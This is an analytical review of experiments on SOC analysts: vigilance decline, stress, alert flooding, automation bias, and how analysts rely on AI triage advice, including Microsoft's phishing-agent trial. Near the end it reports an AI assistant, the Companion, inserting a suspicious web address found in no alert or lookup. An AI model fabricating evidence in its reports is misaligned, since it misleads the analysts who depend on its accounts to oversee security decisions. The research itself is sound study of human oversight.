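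Researchers should write the stopping rules before the first session. A session should end if the participant asks to stop, becomes distressed or ill, or can't stay awake, or if a real incident occurs in the SOC. Someone with no stake in finishing the study should have the authority to end a session. Overloading or sleep-depriving operators who are guarding a live network would put the organisation at risk, so those tests should be run on a practice network.

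The results should include how many people stopped early in each condition. Suppose 20 operators would average 70% accuracy under stress, but the four least accurate, who average 50%, leave early. The remaining 16 average 75%, which makes the stress look less harmful than it was.

Afterwards, the researchers should explain which attacks and threats were invented and repeat the stress and fatigue ratings before anyone leaves. After a test of sleep loss, participants need a way home that doesn't involve driving, and time to sleep before their next shift. The calm session is better held on another day, because testing an operator who is still shaken from the stressful session doesn't fairly measure calm performance.

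### Vigilance experiments in cyber defence

Psychologists have studied long monitoring since the Second World War, when British radar operators began to miss submarines after about half an hour. Norman Mackworth imitated their work with a pointer that moved round a blank clock face and occasionally made a double jump. Correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour. This vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals or respond more slowly during long monitoring, has since appeared in hundreds of laboratory studies.

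Cyber defence has far fewer vigilance tasks. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) found only three built to resemble a security console, all held by the US Air Force.

McIntire and colleagues published the first in 2013. Twenty military and civilian cyber defenders each completed four 40-minute trials while wearing an eye tracker. They memorised three suspicious combinations of network address and port (a number that identifies a service on a machine) and pressed a button whenever one appeared. At the same time, they watched a graph of network traffic in case it crossed a red line. Detection got worse during the trials, starting in under 20 minutes according to the review, which doesn't say how large the decline was.

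Blinks, eye closure and pupil size changed along with detection, so the researchers suggested that eye tracking could reveal when an operator needs a rest. That is plausible, but any two measures that drift over 40 minutes will be correlated. A stronger test would compare people who have been watching for the same length of time and check whether the eye measurements predict which signals they are about to miss.

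In the second task, by Mancuso and colleagues, participants memorised four details of a fictitious hacker's traffic and looked for entries that matched at least three. The display coloured each entry by its number of matches, so participants could ignore the details and wait for purple or red. Guidetti and colleagues object that nobody can know how much mental work the task required.

The third task, from *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016), provides the clearest numbers. For 40 minutes, 24 volunteers from an air force base and the surrounding area watched columns of addresses and ports and pressed a key when the newest entry matched one already on the screen. The researchers varied how often the display changed (8 or 16 times a minute) and the share of changes that contained a match (5% or 20%), and randomly assigned six volunteers to each combination.

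| Speed and share of matches | Matches per 10 minutes | Detected, minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 20% | 16 | 95.8% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Slow, 5% | 4 | 87.5% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Fast, 20% | 32 | 77.1% | 77.6% | 76.6% | 77.6% |
| Fast, 5% | 8 | 60.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% | 43.8% |
| Average | | 80.2% | 81.4% | 79.8% | 69.1% |

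On average, detection stayed near 80% for half an hour and then fell by about 11 percentage points. Speed had a larger effect. Volunteers detected 88.8% of matches on the slow display and 66.5% on the fast one. They also rated the fast display's workload higher (59.6 against 47.6 out of 100), which is independent evidence that the extra speed made the task harder.

The rows for single conditions are less reliable than the average. In the slow condition with few matches, six people saw four matches each in every ten minutes, so the drop from 95.8% to 75.0% is a drop from 23 detections out of 24 to 18. Detection didn't fall in the fast condition with many matches, but the differences between conditions in how detection changed over time were not statistically significant. False alarms were below 1% throughout, so it is hard to tell whether volunteers became worse at recognising matches or only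 more reluctant to press the key.

Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts for this kind of monitoring. The timing of the decline supports the idea, but they didn't test whether a break restores performance, or how long the break would have to be. They acknowledge that software could find such simple matches by itself, but argue that operators have to search by hand when an attack is new and nobody has written a rule for it.

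### Forty minutes and a ten-hour shift

In their review, Guidetti and colleagues doubt that such experiments represent the job. They cite research in which active-duty cyber defenders worked 10.5 hours a day with very few breaks, and suggest that McIntire's 40-minute task may have been a welcome rest for some of them. The tasks also fit on one screen, need almost no security knowledge and let people judge each signal separately, whereas operators have to relate each alert to everything else happening on the network.

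The objection is sound, but a 40-minute test could either understate or overstate the decline over a real shift. Ten hours of work may produce a much larger decline than 40 minutes. But SOC operators talk to colleagues, switch between tasks and partly set their own pace, and Sawyer and colleagues note that varied tasks sometimes produce little or no decline. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* shows that even a laboratory task doesn't always produce a substantial one.

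The newer task by Guidetti and colleagues, the WACDT, was meant to be more realistic. Its participants came from a cyber security research organisation and a pool of trainee government analysts. For an hour they worked across three screens, watching for flickering icons that meant an intruder had touched a decoy file, rating alerts by priority, and reporting any address that had set off too many alerts. Everyone did the task twice, in random order, once with the difficulty rising steadily from minimum to maximum and once with it at maximum throughout.

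Performance fell for 24 of the 25 participants in the version with rising difficulty, and improved for 24 of the 25 when the difficulty stayed at its maximum. These results suggest that the task is not a valid test of vigilance, although Guidetti and colleagues conclude that it is. People do worse as a task gets harder, whether or not their attention is flagging. Only the constant version could reveal a vigilance decrement, and there people got better, probably through practice. The researchers also defined a miss as a wrong action and put inaction in a separate category, so an operator who stopped noticing the icons might not lose any marks.

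There is decent evidence that people get worse at a monotonous search within 40 minutes, but hardly any about a whole shift of investigating alerts. Ndichu and colleagues define the loss of accuracy over a shift, but measuring it requires testing operators throughout one. A practical way to do this is to give them a 15-minute block of prepared alerts in the first, fourth, seventh and tenth hours. The researcher should counterbalance the order of the blocks, and operators should practise beforehand until their scores level off, because otherwise learning could hide fatigue, as it may have done in the WACDT.

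### Flooding operators with harmless alerts

An attacker can deliberately make the work more tiring. Sawyer and colleagues describe a "prevalence denial attack", in which the attacker sends the real attack amid large amounts of traffic that triggers detection rules but that a human can easily recognise as harmless. The software works as designed and passes the alerts on. Operators then have less time for each alert, and because almost all the alerts are harmless, they come to expect that the next one will be too.

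The expectation does damage of its own. *Hacking The Human*, a study that used an email task, describes a "prevalence effect": people find rare signals harder to detect, even after allowing for how seldom they occur. Accuracy falls logarithmically as signals become rarer, which means that each tenfold drop in frequency costs about the same number of percentage points. (This can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't fall below zero.)

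In Sawyer and colleagues' experiment, rarity reduced accuracy mainly when people had to work quickly. On the slow display, volunteers found 89.1% of matches when matches were common and 88.5% when they were rare. On the fast display, they found 77.2% and 55.7%. The difference in rarity's effect between the displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), which is unsurprising with six people in each condition. If the difference is real, a flood is particularly dangerous because it both makes attacks rarer and speeds up the work.

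The experiment only approximated a flood, because doubling the speed also doubled the number of matches, whereas a flood adds harmless alerts without adding attacks. Suppose operators normally see 25 alerts an hour, of which five are attacks. The flooded queue should have 100 alerts an hour with the same five attacks, so the share of attacks drops from 20% to 5%. Adding a third queue, with 100 alerts and 20 attacks an hour, separates the effects of volume and rarity. Comparing it with the normal queue isolates the effect of volume, and comparing it with the flooded queue isolates the effect of rarity.

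Even a 5% share of attacks is 500 times the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues measured in a working SOC before screening. Experiments with many attacks probably overstate how many an operator would catch on a normal day, although they can still show which of two conditions is worse. Sawyer and colleagues consider adding artificial attacks to the queue to keep operators alert, but warn that this also tends to raise false alarms.

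### Testing pressure and AI advice together

An AI tool might help operators stay accurate under stress by doing part of their work. It might also make them less accurate if they stop checking its advice when tired or hurried. A two-by-two design can detect both effects. Operators judge comparable alerts in four conditions: calm without the tool, calm with it, under stress without it, and under stress with it.

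| | Calm | Under stress | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: accuracy without the aid | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| All cases: accuracy with the aid | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| **Benefit of the aid** | **10 points** | **16 points** | **+6** |
| Cases where the aid is wrong: accuracy without it | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Cases where the aid is wrong: accuracy with it | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| **Harm from the aid** | **20 points** | **30 points** | **+10** |

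Over all cases, stress costs unaided operators ten points and aided operators only four, so the aid's benefit grows by six points. A manager who saw only that result might give the aid to every overloaded team. But on the cases where the aid is wrong, its harm grows by ten points. (The example assumes that unaided operators find those cases no harder than the rest.)

Both results can come from operators agreeing with the aid more often under stress. If the aid is wrong in a tenth of cases, the figures imply that aided accuracy on the other nine tenths falls only slightly, from 93.3% to 91.1%. The average looks good because those cases are so common. An attacker who can find or create cases that fool the aid faces an operator who is right only 40% of the time.

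The comparison needs all four conditions. A study that tests only aided operators can show that stress lowers their accuracy by four points, but not whether it would have fallen further without the aid.

The design needs a lot of data because it compares two differences, each of which is uncertain. A study would need about 1,270 independent decisions in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point growth in benefit at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the ten-point growth in harm would take about 670 decisions per condition on cases where the aid is wrong. If the aid is wrong a tenth of the time, that means about 6,700 decisions per condition, which is why researchers plant errors. Having each operator work in all four conditions reduces the number of decisions needed, provided the order varies between operators.

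### What recent experiments have tested

Few studies measure stress, accuracy and the use of AI advice together, and such studies are especially rare in cyber defence. Recent experiments on alert triage have tended to measure workload as an outcome of the AI's design instead of varying it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge 16 alerts each, varied the type of explanation they saw, and recorded accuracy, time, trust and workload. *ContextBuddy* recorded similar measures while varying how much of each alert's data participants saw. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes, as future work, a 40-person study meant to reflect high alert volume.

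Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, go furthest in assuming that operators review alerts less accurately under pressure. They propose that a submarine's defence software estimate the crew's workload from data the vessel already records, and show the operator fewer low-value alerts when workload is high. More than 15 nearby vessels on the tracking display, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high workload. The plan makes sense only if the assumption is true. They call it a hypothesis and say they would publish a result that contradicted it.

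The closest match to the two-by-two design comes from medicine. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and, two weeks later, saw an AI's estimate for each image. In both rounds, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall and reduced the accuracy lost to time pressure, as in the invented example. The experts also relied on it more when hurried, but even then their own first estimate influenced the final answer slightly more than the AI's did.

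The results on harm are less clear. In about 7% of the aided estimates, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct answer, meaning one on the right side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. This was no more common under time pressure, but the errors were larger. The 28 experts each made 20 aided estimates, 560 in all, so 7% is roughly 39 cases, or about 20 with a time limit and 20 without if they were evenly split. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in frequency, and its finding about larger errors is tentative. The experts also all worked without AI first, so some of the improvement with AI may have come from practice.

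Baker and colleagues found that wrong AI cues did much greater harm in their drone task. Across all the dim-light trials with AI cues, the average participant was right about 84% of the time, but when the cue was wrong, accuracy fell to 43.5%, which is worse than guessing. The analysis of wrong cues covers only the dim condition, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the dim light.

*Offloading Score* (2026) tested a new measure of reliance on AI by giving programmers either one hour or four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people in each condition. It assumed that time pressure increases reliance, so the measure would pass if it gave higher scores to the people with one hour. That is a reasonable way to check a measure, but the result isn't independent evidence that hurried people rely more on AI.

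The assumption may not hold everywhere, since Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Experiments summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, suggest that the effect may depend on when the advice arrives. In one, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In another, people decided first, and those with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation. Extra time seems to help people reconsider whatever they saw or thought first. A SOC tool that shows its verdict as soon as the alert opens resembles the first experiment, so short deadlines could be risky there.

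Researchers could test this in cyber defence by extending an existing trial. Bono randomly assigned participants to triage suspicious emails with an AI's verdicts or without any AI. A third group saw the emails in the order the AI had chosen, but not its verdicts. Participants who saw the verdicts were told that about 80% of the AI's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" ones were correct. If a random half of each group also had a tight deadline, the trial could measure how time pressure changes the benefit of the AI's verdicts, the harm from its errors, and the separate effect of its ordering of the emails.

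## Testing whether operators rely on the machine correctly

Suppose a machine is right about nine alerts in ten. An operator who accepts all its advice will also be right nine times in ten, but will miss every attack that the machine misses. The rate at which operators accept advice therefore says little about whether they rely on it correctly. A test also has to record whether the advice was right, which gives four outcomes. For the finance laptop, they might look like this:

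| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | The machine calls the ransomware an attack, and the operator escalates the alert | The machine calls the ransomware an attack, but the operator closes the alert (under-reliance) |
| **Advice is wrong** | The machine calls the ransomware a backup job, and the operator closes the alert (over-reliance) | The machine calls the ransomware a backup job, but the operator escalates the alert |

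Operators rely on the machine appropriately when they accept its correct advice and reject its wrong advice. Automation bias pushes them towards over-reliance. They may act on a false alarm, or miss an attack because the machine classified it as harmless. A good machine rarely makes either error during a short test, so researchers plant errors of both kinds.

### Judging before seeing the advice

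The four outcomes don't show whether the advice changed the operator's mind. An operator who closes the laptop alert after the machine calls it a backup job may have been about to close it anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. They set aside the cases where the first decision already matched the advice, and calculate two measures from the rest:

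Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right decisions kept / cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong

Two invented operators show why the first decision matters. Each reviews 100 alerts, and the machine is right about 80 of them. These are the results for those 80:

| | Operator A | Operator B |
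|---|---|---|
| First verdict wrong | 16 | 40 |
| Switched to the right advice | 4 | 28 |
| Final verdict right | 68 (85%) | 68 (85%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 25% | 70% |

Operator A is good at the job but rarely follows the machine's advice, while operator B needs a lot of help and usually takes it. Without the first verdicts, the two would look identical.

Researchers need both measures because an operator who always switches to the machine's answer scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. More generally, if an operator switches equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the two measures add up to 100%. Only a higher total shows that the operator can tell right advice from wrong. This resembles the distinction between criterion and sensitivity, because an operator who switches more readily isn't necessarily better at knowing when to switch.

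In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right about half. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. These add up to only 101.5%, which means that participants switched almost as often when they shouldn't have (28% of cases) as when they should have (about 30%). Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects a reluctance to switch.

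Asking operators for a first decision can itself change how they use the advice. *ContextBuddy* cites evidence that delaying a recommendation reduces over-reliance but can cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts. Many SOC tools show their verdict as soon as the alert opens, so operators may be less independent at work than in such a test. Alternatively, a control group can judge the same cases without advice, which shows how the advice changes decisions on average but not which operators it misled.

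Most researchers choose the first method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 asked for a decision before and after the advice. Twenty of the 22 also used novices. The studies define over-reliance differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. About ten count every wrong decision that follows wrong advice, even if the person would have been wrong anyway, while Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person abandoned a right answer.

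### Reported trust and observed reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour that they can observe in the decision log. An operator may distrust a tool but follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it in general but overrule it on one odd alert.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied on the AI agreed with it more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Agreement includes accepting wrong advice, so it does not measure appropriate reliance.

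Trust can also stay flat or fall while decisions improve. Participants in the *ContextBuddy* test were much more accurate when they saw only the data the assistant had selected, but their average trust rating went from 5.23 to 4.95. A SOC that judged the assistant by that rating might have rejected it.

The opposite mistake is to treat more trust as better. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* reports "trust calibration" scores between 54.2 and 77.9 for four styles of explanation. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is, but these scores come from a general questionnaire about trust in automation, on which a higher score means more trust, whether or not the AI is reliable.

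### Microsoft's phishing trial

The best evidence on reliance in security work comes from Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent. It involved 167 professional analysts from outside the company, each of whom judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

- 52 controls saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
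- 56 analysts saw the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious first, together with its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
- 59 analysts saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but didn't know that an AI had arranged them.

The emails came from a set of 93, of which experts had judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors to study how people handle its mistakes. He reversed the agent's verdict on some emails and attached an explanation that fitted the wrong verdict. For example, he gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

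Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. The agent was right about the other 23, of which four were attacks. So four of its five "malicious" verdicts (80%) and 19 of its 20 "not malicious" verdicts (95%) were correct. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts to expect these rates.

### What the headline gains assume

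Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the controls. Nobody in the trial worked at that rate, which Bono calculated for a different way of working. Analysts would see only the emails that the agent flags, and the agent would close the rest, as Microsoft's product does. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious.

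Most of the gain follows from those assumptions. If 11.8% of emails are malicious, a control finds one in every eight or nine. An analyst who sees only the output of a perfect filter finds one in every email. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this filtering and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Less favourable assumptions give smaller gains:

| Assumed share of malicious emails | Perfect agent | Agent with 80% precision and recall |
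|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 6.5 times | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 4.0 times | 3.1 times |

Even the lowest of these is a large gain. But attacks found per minute is a poor measure of safety because Bono's formula for the analysts with the agent doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent that missed half of all attacks would get the same score as one that missed none, if their "malicious" verdicts were equally precise and analysts handled them equally well.

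The second headline figure is a 77% improvement in F1, from 0.53 for the controls to 0.93. It also assumes a perfect agent that closes everything it considers harmless. Analysts never see a harmless email, so they can't raise a false alarm and their precision is 100% by design. With an agent that has 80% precision and recall, F1 is 0.77, a gain of 48%.

That gain comes entirely from fewer false alarms. Of every 100 attacks, the imperfect agent would close 20 before any analyst saw them, and analysts would wrongly dismiss about ten of the others. The team would miss about 30, compared with 21 for the controls. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that recall falls by four percentage points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.497), and concludes that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection. But he set out to test whether recall would stay within about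 three points of manual work, and a non-significant loss of four points doesn't show that it did.

### Attacks that the agent had cleared

The planted errors show how analysts reacted to the agent's verdicts. This table compares the analysts who saw those verdicts with controls who judged the same kinds of email unaided:

| Type of email | What the table counts | Saw the verdict | Controls | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
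| Attack, rightly flagged | Called malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | Called harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Called malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Attack, wrongly cleared | Called harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Of the analysts who saw the agent clear an attack email, 46% missed the attack (roughly 26 of 56), compared with 17% of controls shown the same kind of email (roughly 9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 46 percentage points.

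The agent's clearances made analysts less willing to call an email malicious, but no better at telling which emails were. Among emails the agent had cleared, controls had a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 35%, while analysts who saw the verdict had rates of 54% and 14%. Sensitivity (d′) differed little between the groups, at about 1.34 for controls and 1.18 for analysts who saw the verdict. The criterion (c) was −0.28 for controls and 0.49 for the others, a large shift towards "harmless".

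Some of that shift was reasonable. The analysts expected 95% of clearances to be correct, and Bono's scoring gave four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. An analyst who accepted all 20 clearances without reading the emails would have scored 19 points on them. The analysts who saw the verdicts averaged about 18.5, and the controls' rates correspond to about 15.7. Speed also counted towards pay, which ranged from $35 to $85 for anyone who made a genuine effort. The same behaviour would be a mistake in a SOC where one missed phishing email can do far more harm than four false alarms, but operators there might also be more careful.

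The order of the emails may also explain part of the difference. Analysts who saw the verdicts worked through the five flagged emails first, so they met the wrongly cleared attack among 20 emails that were nearly all harmless, whereas controls could meet it anywhere. The third group is the right comparison because it had the same order without the verdicts, but Bono's published comparison of errors covers only the other two groups.

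Bono concludes that analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious, since those who saw such verdicts were not significantly more likely to label a harmless email malicious. But the confidence interval for that six-point difference runs from about −13 to 25 points, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect.

He also points out that analysts with the agent spent 53% longer on each malicious email, about 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but only minutes are plausible for a task that involves opening a folder of evidence.) The extra time could mean they investigated more carefully. It could also reflect inexperience, because most of their malicious emails were among the first five they saw, when people are still learning how a task works.

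Microsoft was testing its own product in this trial, so an independent repetition would be valuable. The pay scheme rewarded speed, but Bono didn't vary time pressure or stress.

### Whether people should check what the agent clears

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had cleared. Without their review, all of those attacks would have got through. Bono nevertheless infers that analysts should skip the emails that the agent clears. He argues that they tend to agree with the agent anyway, so their review takes time and adds little protection.

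His results also suggest another option, a second review in which the analyst can't see the agent's verdict. The controls' results are a rough guide to how well that would work. For 1,000 cleared emails, of which 50 are attacks as in the trial, the three options compare as follows:

| Option | Attacks missed | False alarms | Analysts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 50 | 0 | None |
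| Review with the verdict visible | 23 | 133 | About 31 hours |
| Review with the verdict hidden | 8 or 9 | About 333 | About 40 hours |

Reviewers would catch about 14 more attacks with the verdict hidden than with it shown, but they would also raise 200 more false alarms and take nine more hours. Whether any review is worthwhile depends on how often the agent's clearances are wrong and how much work a missed attack causes. If a false alarm wastes another ten minutes, the hidden review saves more work than it takes when a missed attack causes more than about 2.3 hours of work. If only 0.5% of cleared emails are attacks, instead of 5%, the break-even point rises to about 24 hours. An email that leads to a stolen account could easily cause that much work, but many phishing emails do no harm because nobody clicks on them.

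The controls' results probably overstate how well the hidden review would work. A fifth of the controls' emails were attacks, while reviewers of cleared emails would see far fewer and might stop expecting any. Reviewers who knew that every email in their queue had been cleared would also know the verdict without seeing it. A SOC could avoid that by mixing cleared and flagged emails and hiding the verdict on all of them, but it would lose some of the agent's help with the flagged ones.

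So Bono's data support skipping the emails the agent clears only when it misses very little, which a SOC can't know without checking. Reviewing a random tenth of cleared emails with the agent's verdict hidden would take about four hours per 1,000 emails. It would catch few attacks but show roughly how many the agent was missing. To compare the options, researchers could plant known attacks among cleared emails and randomly assign each email to no review, review with the verdict visible, or review with the verdict hidden.

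### Explanations and confidence displays

In several experiments, explanations have mainly made people more willing to follow a machine, although designers often hope they will help people notice when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If most advice is right, people can raise their score by following it more often, without getting any better at judging it.

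Examples can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people took more of the AI's correct advice (higher relative AI reliance) when explanations included examples than when they only showed which features mattered. People given examples also took more of its wrong advice than people given no explanation, with relative self-reliance falling by between 1.0% and 24.6%.

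The hotel-review experiment had a slightly better result. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05), while relative self-reliance hardly changed, at 69.5%. The two measures add up to about 108%, so participants became a little better at knowing when to switch, though they didn't report more trust in the AI.

Across the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review, methods that make people think before accepting advice, or give them a second opinion, tended to help. Explanations based on examples or features had no clear effect overall, and neither did showing the AI's uncertainty.

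Studies of security tasks are smaller. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge network traffic, first alone and then with a chatbot, or for some of the email group in the opposite order. None was a professional security analyst. The researchers counted how people responded to the chatbot's advice:

| Response to the advice | Phishing emails | Network traffic |
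|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 3 | 5 |

These counts give a relative AI reliance of 64% for emails (14 of 22) and 70% for network traffic (14 of 20). They leave out the cases where people kept a right answer against wrong advice, so we can't calculate relative self-reliance or tell whether the three harmful switches were a reassuring rate, such as three in 30 chances, or an alarming one, such as three in four.

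In the email task, the odds that a participant followed the chatbot's advice were nearly five times as high when it gave a definite answer (p = 0.026). Tariq and colleagues conclude that confident wording can amplify errors. That is plausible, but they didn't assign the wording at random. The chatbot may have been more definite about obvious emails, where participants would have agreed with it anyway. Giving the same advice to all participants, in firm wording for half and cautious wording for the rest, would show whether the wording itself affects how often people follow it.

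In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, accuracy was 65% with a confidence bar, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar that participants could expand into a written reason. The panel was the slowest, at 21.2 seconds per alert, and the most demanding, with a workload score of 58.3 compared with 37.5 for the bar alone.

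Every participant in that study got some form of explanation, so it can't show whether any of the four forms was better than none. Participants changed their first judgement in 23% of cases with the expandable display and 12% with the bar alone, but the study didn't separate right advice from wrong, so these figures don't show whether the changes were improvements. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, which is a useful warning, though it rests on how a few people behaved.

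*ContextBuddy* tested an assistant that selected the parts of an alert's data that seemed most relevant and showed the evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending a verdict. Participants were more accurate with it and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. When they could bring back the rest of the data, accuracy fell to the unaided level, though that condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Only one of the 13 participants had ever used an intrusion detection system. Experienced operators might know what to ignore without help, and might notice when the assistant had hidden something important.

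Giving operators evidence they can check quickly may be more useful than giving them an explanation. At the university SOC, for example, the language model behind the Companion couldn't produce the screenshots attached to its reports, so each one was good evidence that a lookup had happened, but the screenshots covered only what the Companion had looked up. In one case it named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but a single case doesn't show how often analysts catch fabrications.

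Confidence scores create a different problem, because operators have to know what to do with the number. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives the probability above which an operator should escalate:

t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the escalation threshold t is 1/11, or about 9%. Operators should therefore escalate an alert marked "30% likely to be an attack", although many people would read 30% as "probably fine". The rule works only if the machine's probabilities are accurate.

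The same work reports that badly presented confidence scores greatly increase missed attacks, but no people took part. It compared simulated analysts who escalate only above 70% with a rule that escalates above 50%. With the same scores, a higher threshold cannot reduce misses, so the result follows from the assumed thresholds. Whether real operators behave this way when they see a confidence score is still untested.

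### How many errors to plant, and when

Too many planted errors will make operators suspicious. If a machine is wrong about 2% of alerts at work but 20% in a test, operators will probably check it more carefully in the test, so the test will understate automation bias. Too few errors make the results imprecise. Suppose an operator reviews 500 alerts, the machine is wrong about ten, and the operator's first verdict is right in eight of those. Each time the operator switches to the machine's wrong verdict, relative self-reliance drops by 12.5 percentage points. Giving each operator a few errors and pooling the results from many operators is better than ranking individuals on so few cases.

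The timing of errors may matter too. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, propose that operators' early experience with a tool determines how much they rely on it later. Operators who see it fail early would keep doubting it even after it improves, and those who see it succeed would gradually stop checking it. The study's participants all saw the same alerts in the same order, so it can't separate the effect of early errors from differences between people. The idea is best treated as a hypothesis, but if it is right, a SOC whose new tool performs badly in its first week might lose the tool's benefit for months.

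Testing the hypothesis would take two randomly assigned groups and 60 alerts. One group would get four pieces of wrong advice in the first 20 alerts and none in the next 20, and the other would get these two blocks in the opposite order. The last 20 alerts would be identical for both groups and include two more errors. If early errors have a lasting effect, the first group should rely on the machine less in that final block, even though both groups have seen the same advice on the same alerts. Lower relative AI reliance in the first group would mean the early errors had made operators reject good advice, while higher relative self-reliance would mean the errors had made operators better at resisting bad advice.

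## Testing whether the team beats the human or the machine alone

An operator who catches some of the machine's errors can still make its results worse by rejecting too much of its right advice. Complementarity, C, shows whether the team avoids this. It is the team's score minus the better of the two solo scores:

C = T − max(H, M)

T is the team's score, H the human's and M the machine's, all on comparable cases. The earlier team correctly judged 85 of every 100 alerts, compared with 90 for the software alone and 80 for the operator alone. The team beat the operator by five points, but C is −5 because it scored five points lower than the software.

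### What it takes to beat the better member

If the operator and the software make unrelated mistakes, both are right about 72 of the 100 alerts and both are wrong about two. Only the software is right about 18, and only the operator is right about eight. Assuming that the operator never changes a verdict the software agrees with, the team's score depends entirely on those 26 disagreements:

T = 72 + 18r + 8s

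Here r is relative AI reliance (how often the operator switches to the software's right answer) and s is relative self-reliance (how often the operator keeps a right answer when the software is wrong).

| How the operator settles disagreements | r | s | T | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100% | 0% | 90 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 85 | −5 |
| Picks the right side 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 90.2 | +0.2 |
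| Picks the right side 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 92.8 | +2.8 |
| Always picks the right side | 100% | 100% | 98 | +8 |

The team that scored 85 may therefore have had an operator who couldn't tell right advice from wrong. To match the software, an operator who is equally good at both kinds of disagreement has to settle 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, or 69%. If the software were right 99% of the time, that figure would rise to 96%. Better software makes complementarity harder to achieve, even when the operator's judgement hasn't changed.

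Using the higher of two measured scores as the baseline also tends to set it too high, because the higher score is partly luck. If the operator and the machine are each right 85% of the time in the long run, the better of their scores on 100 alerts will average about 87%. It is safer to compare the team with each member separately and to claim complementarity only if the team clearly beats both.

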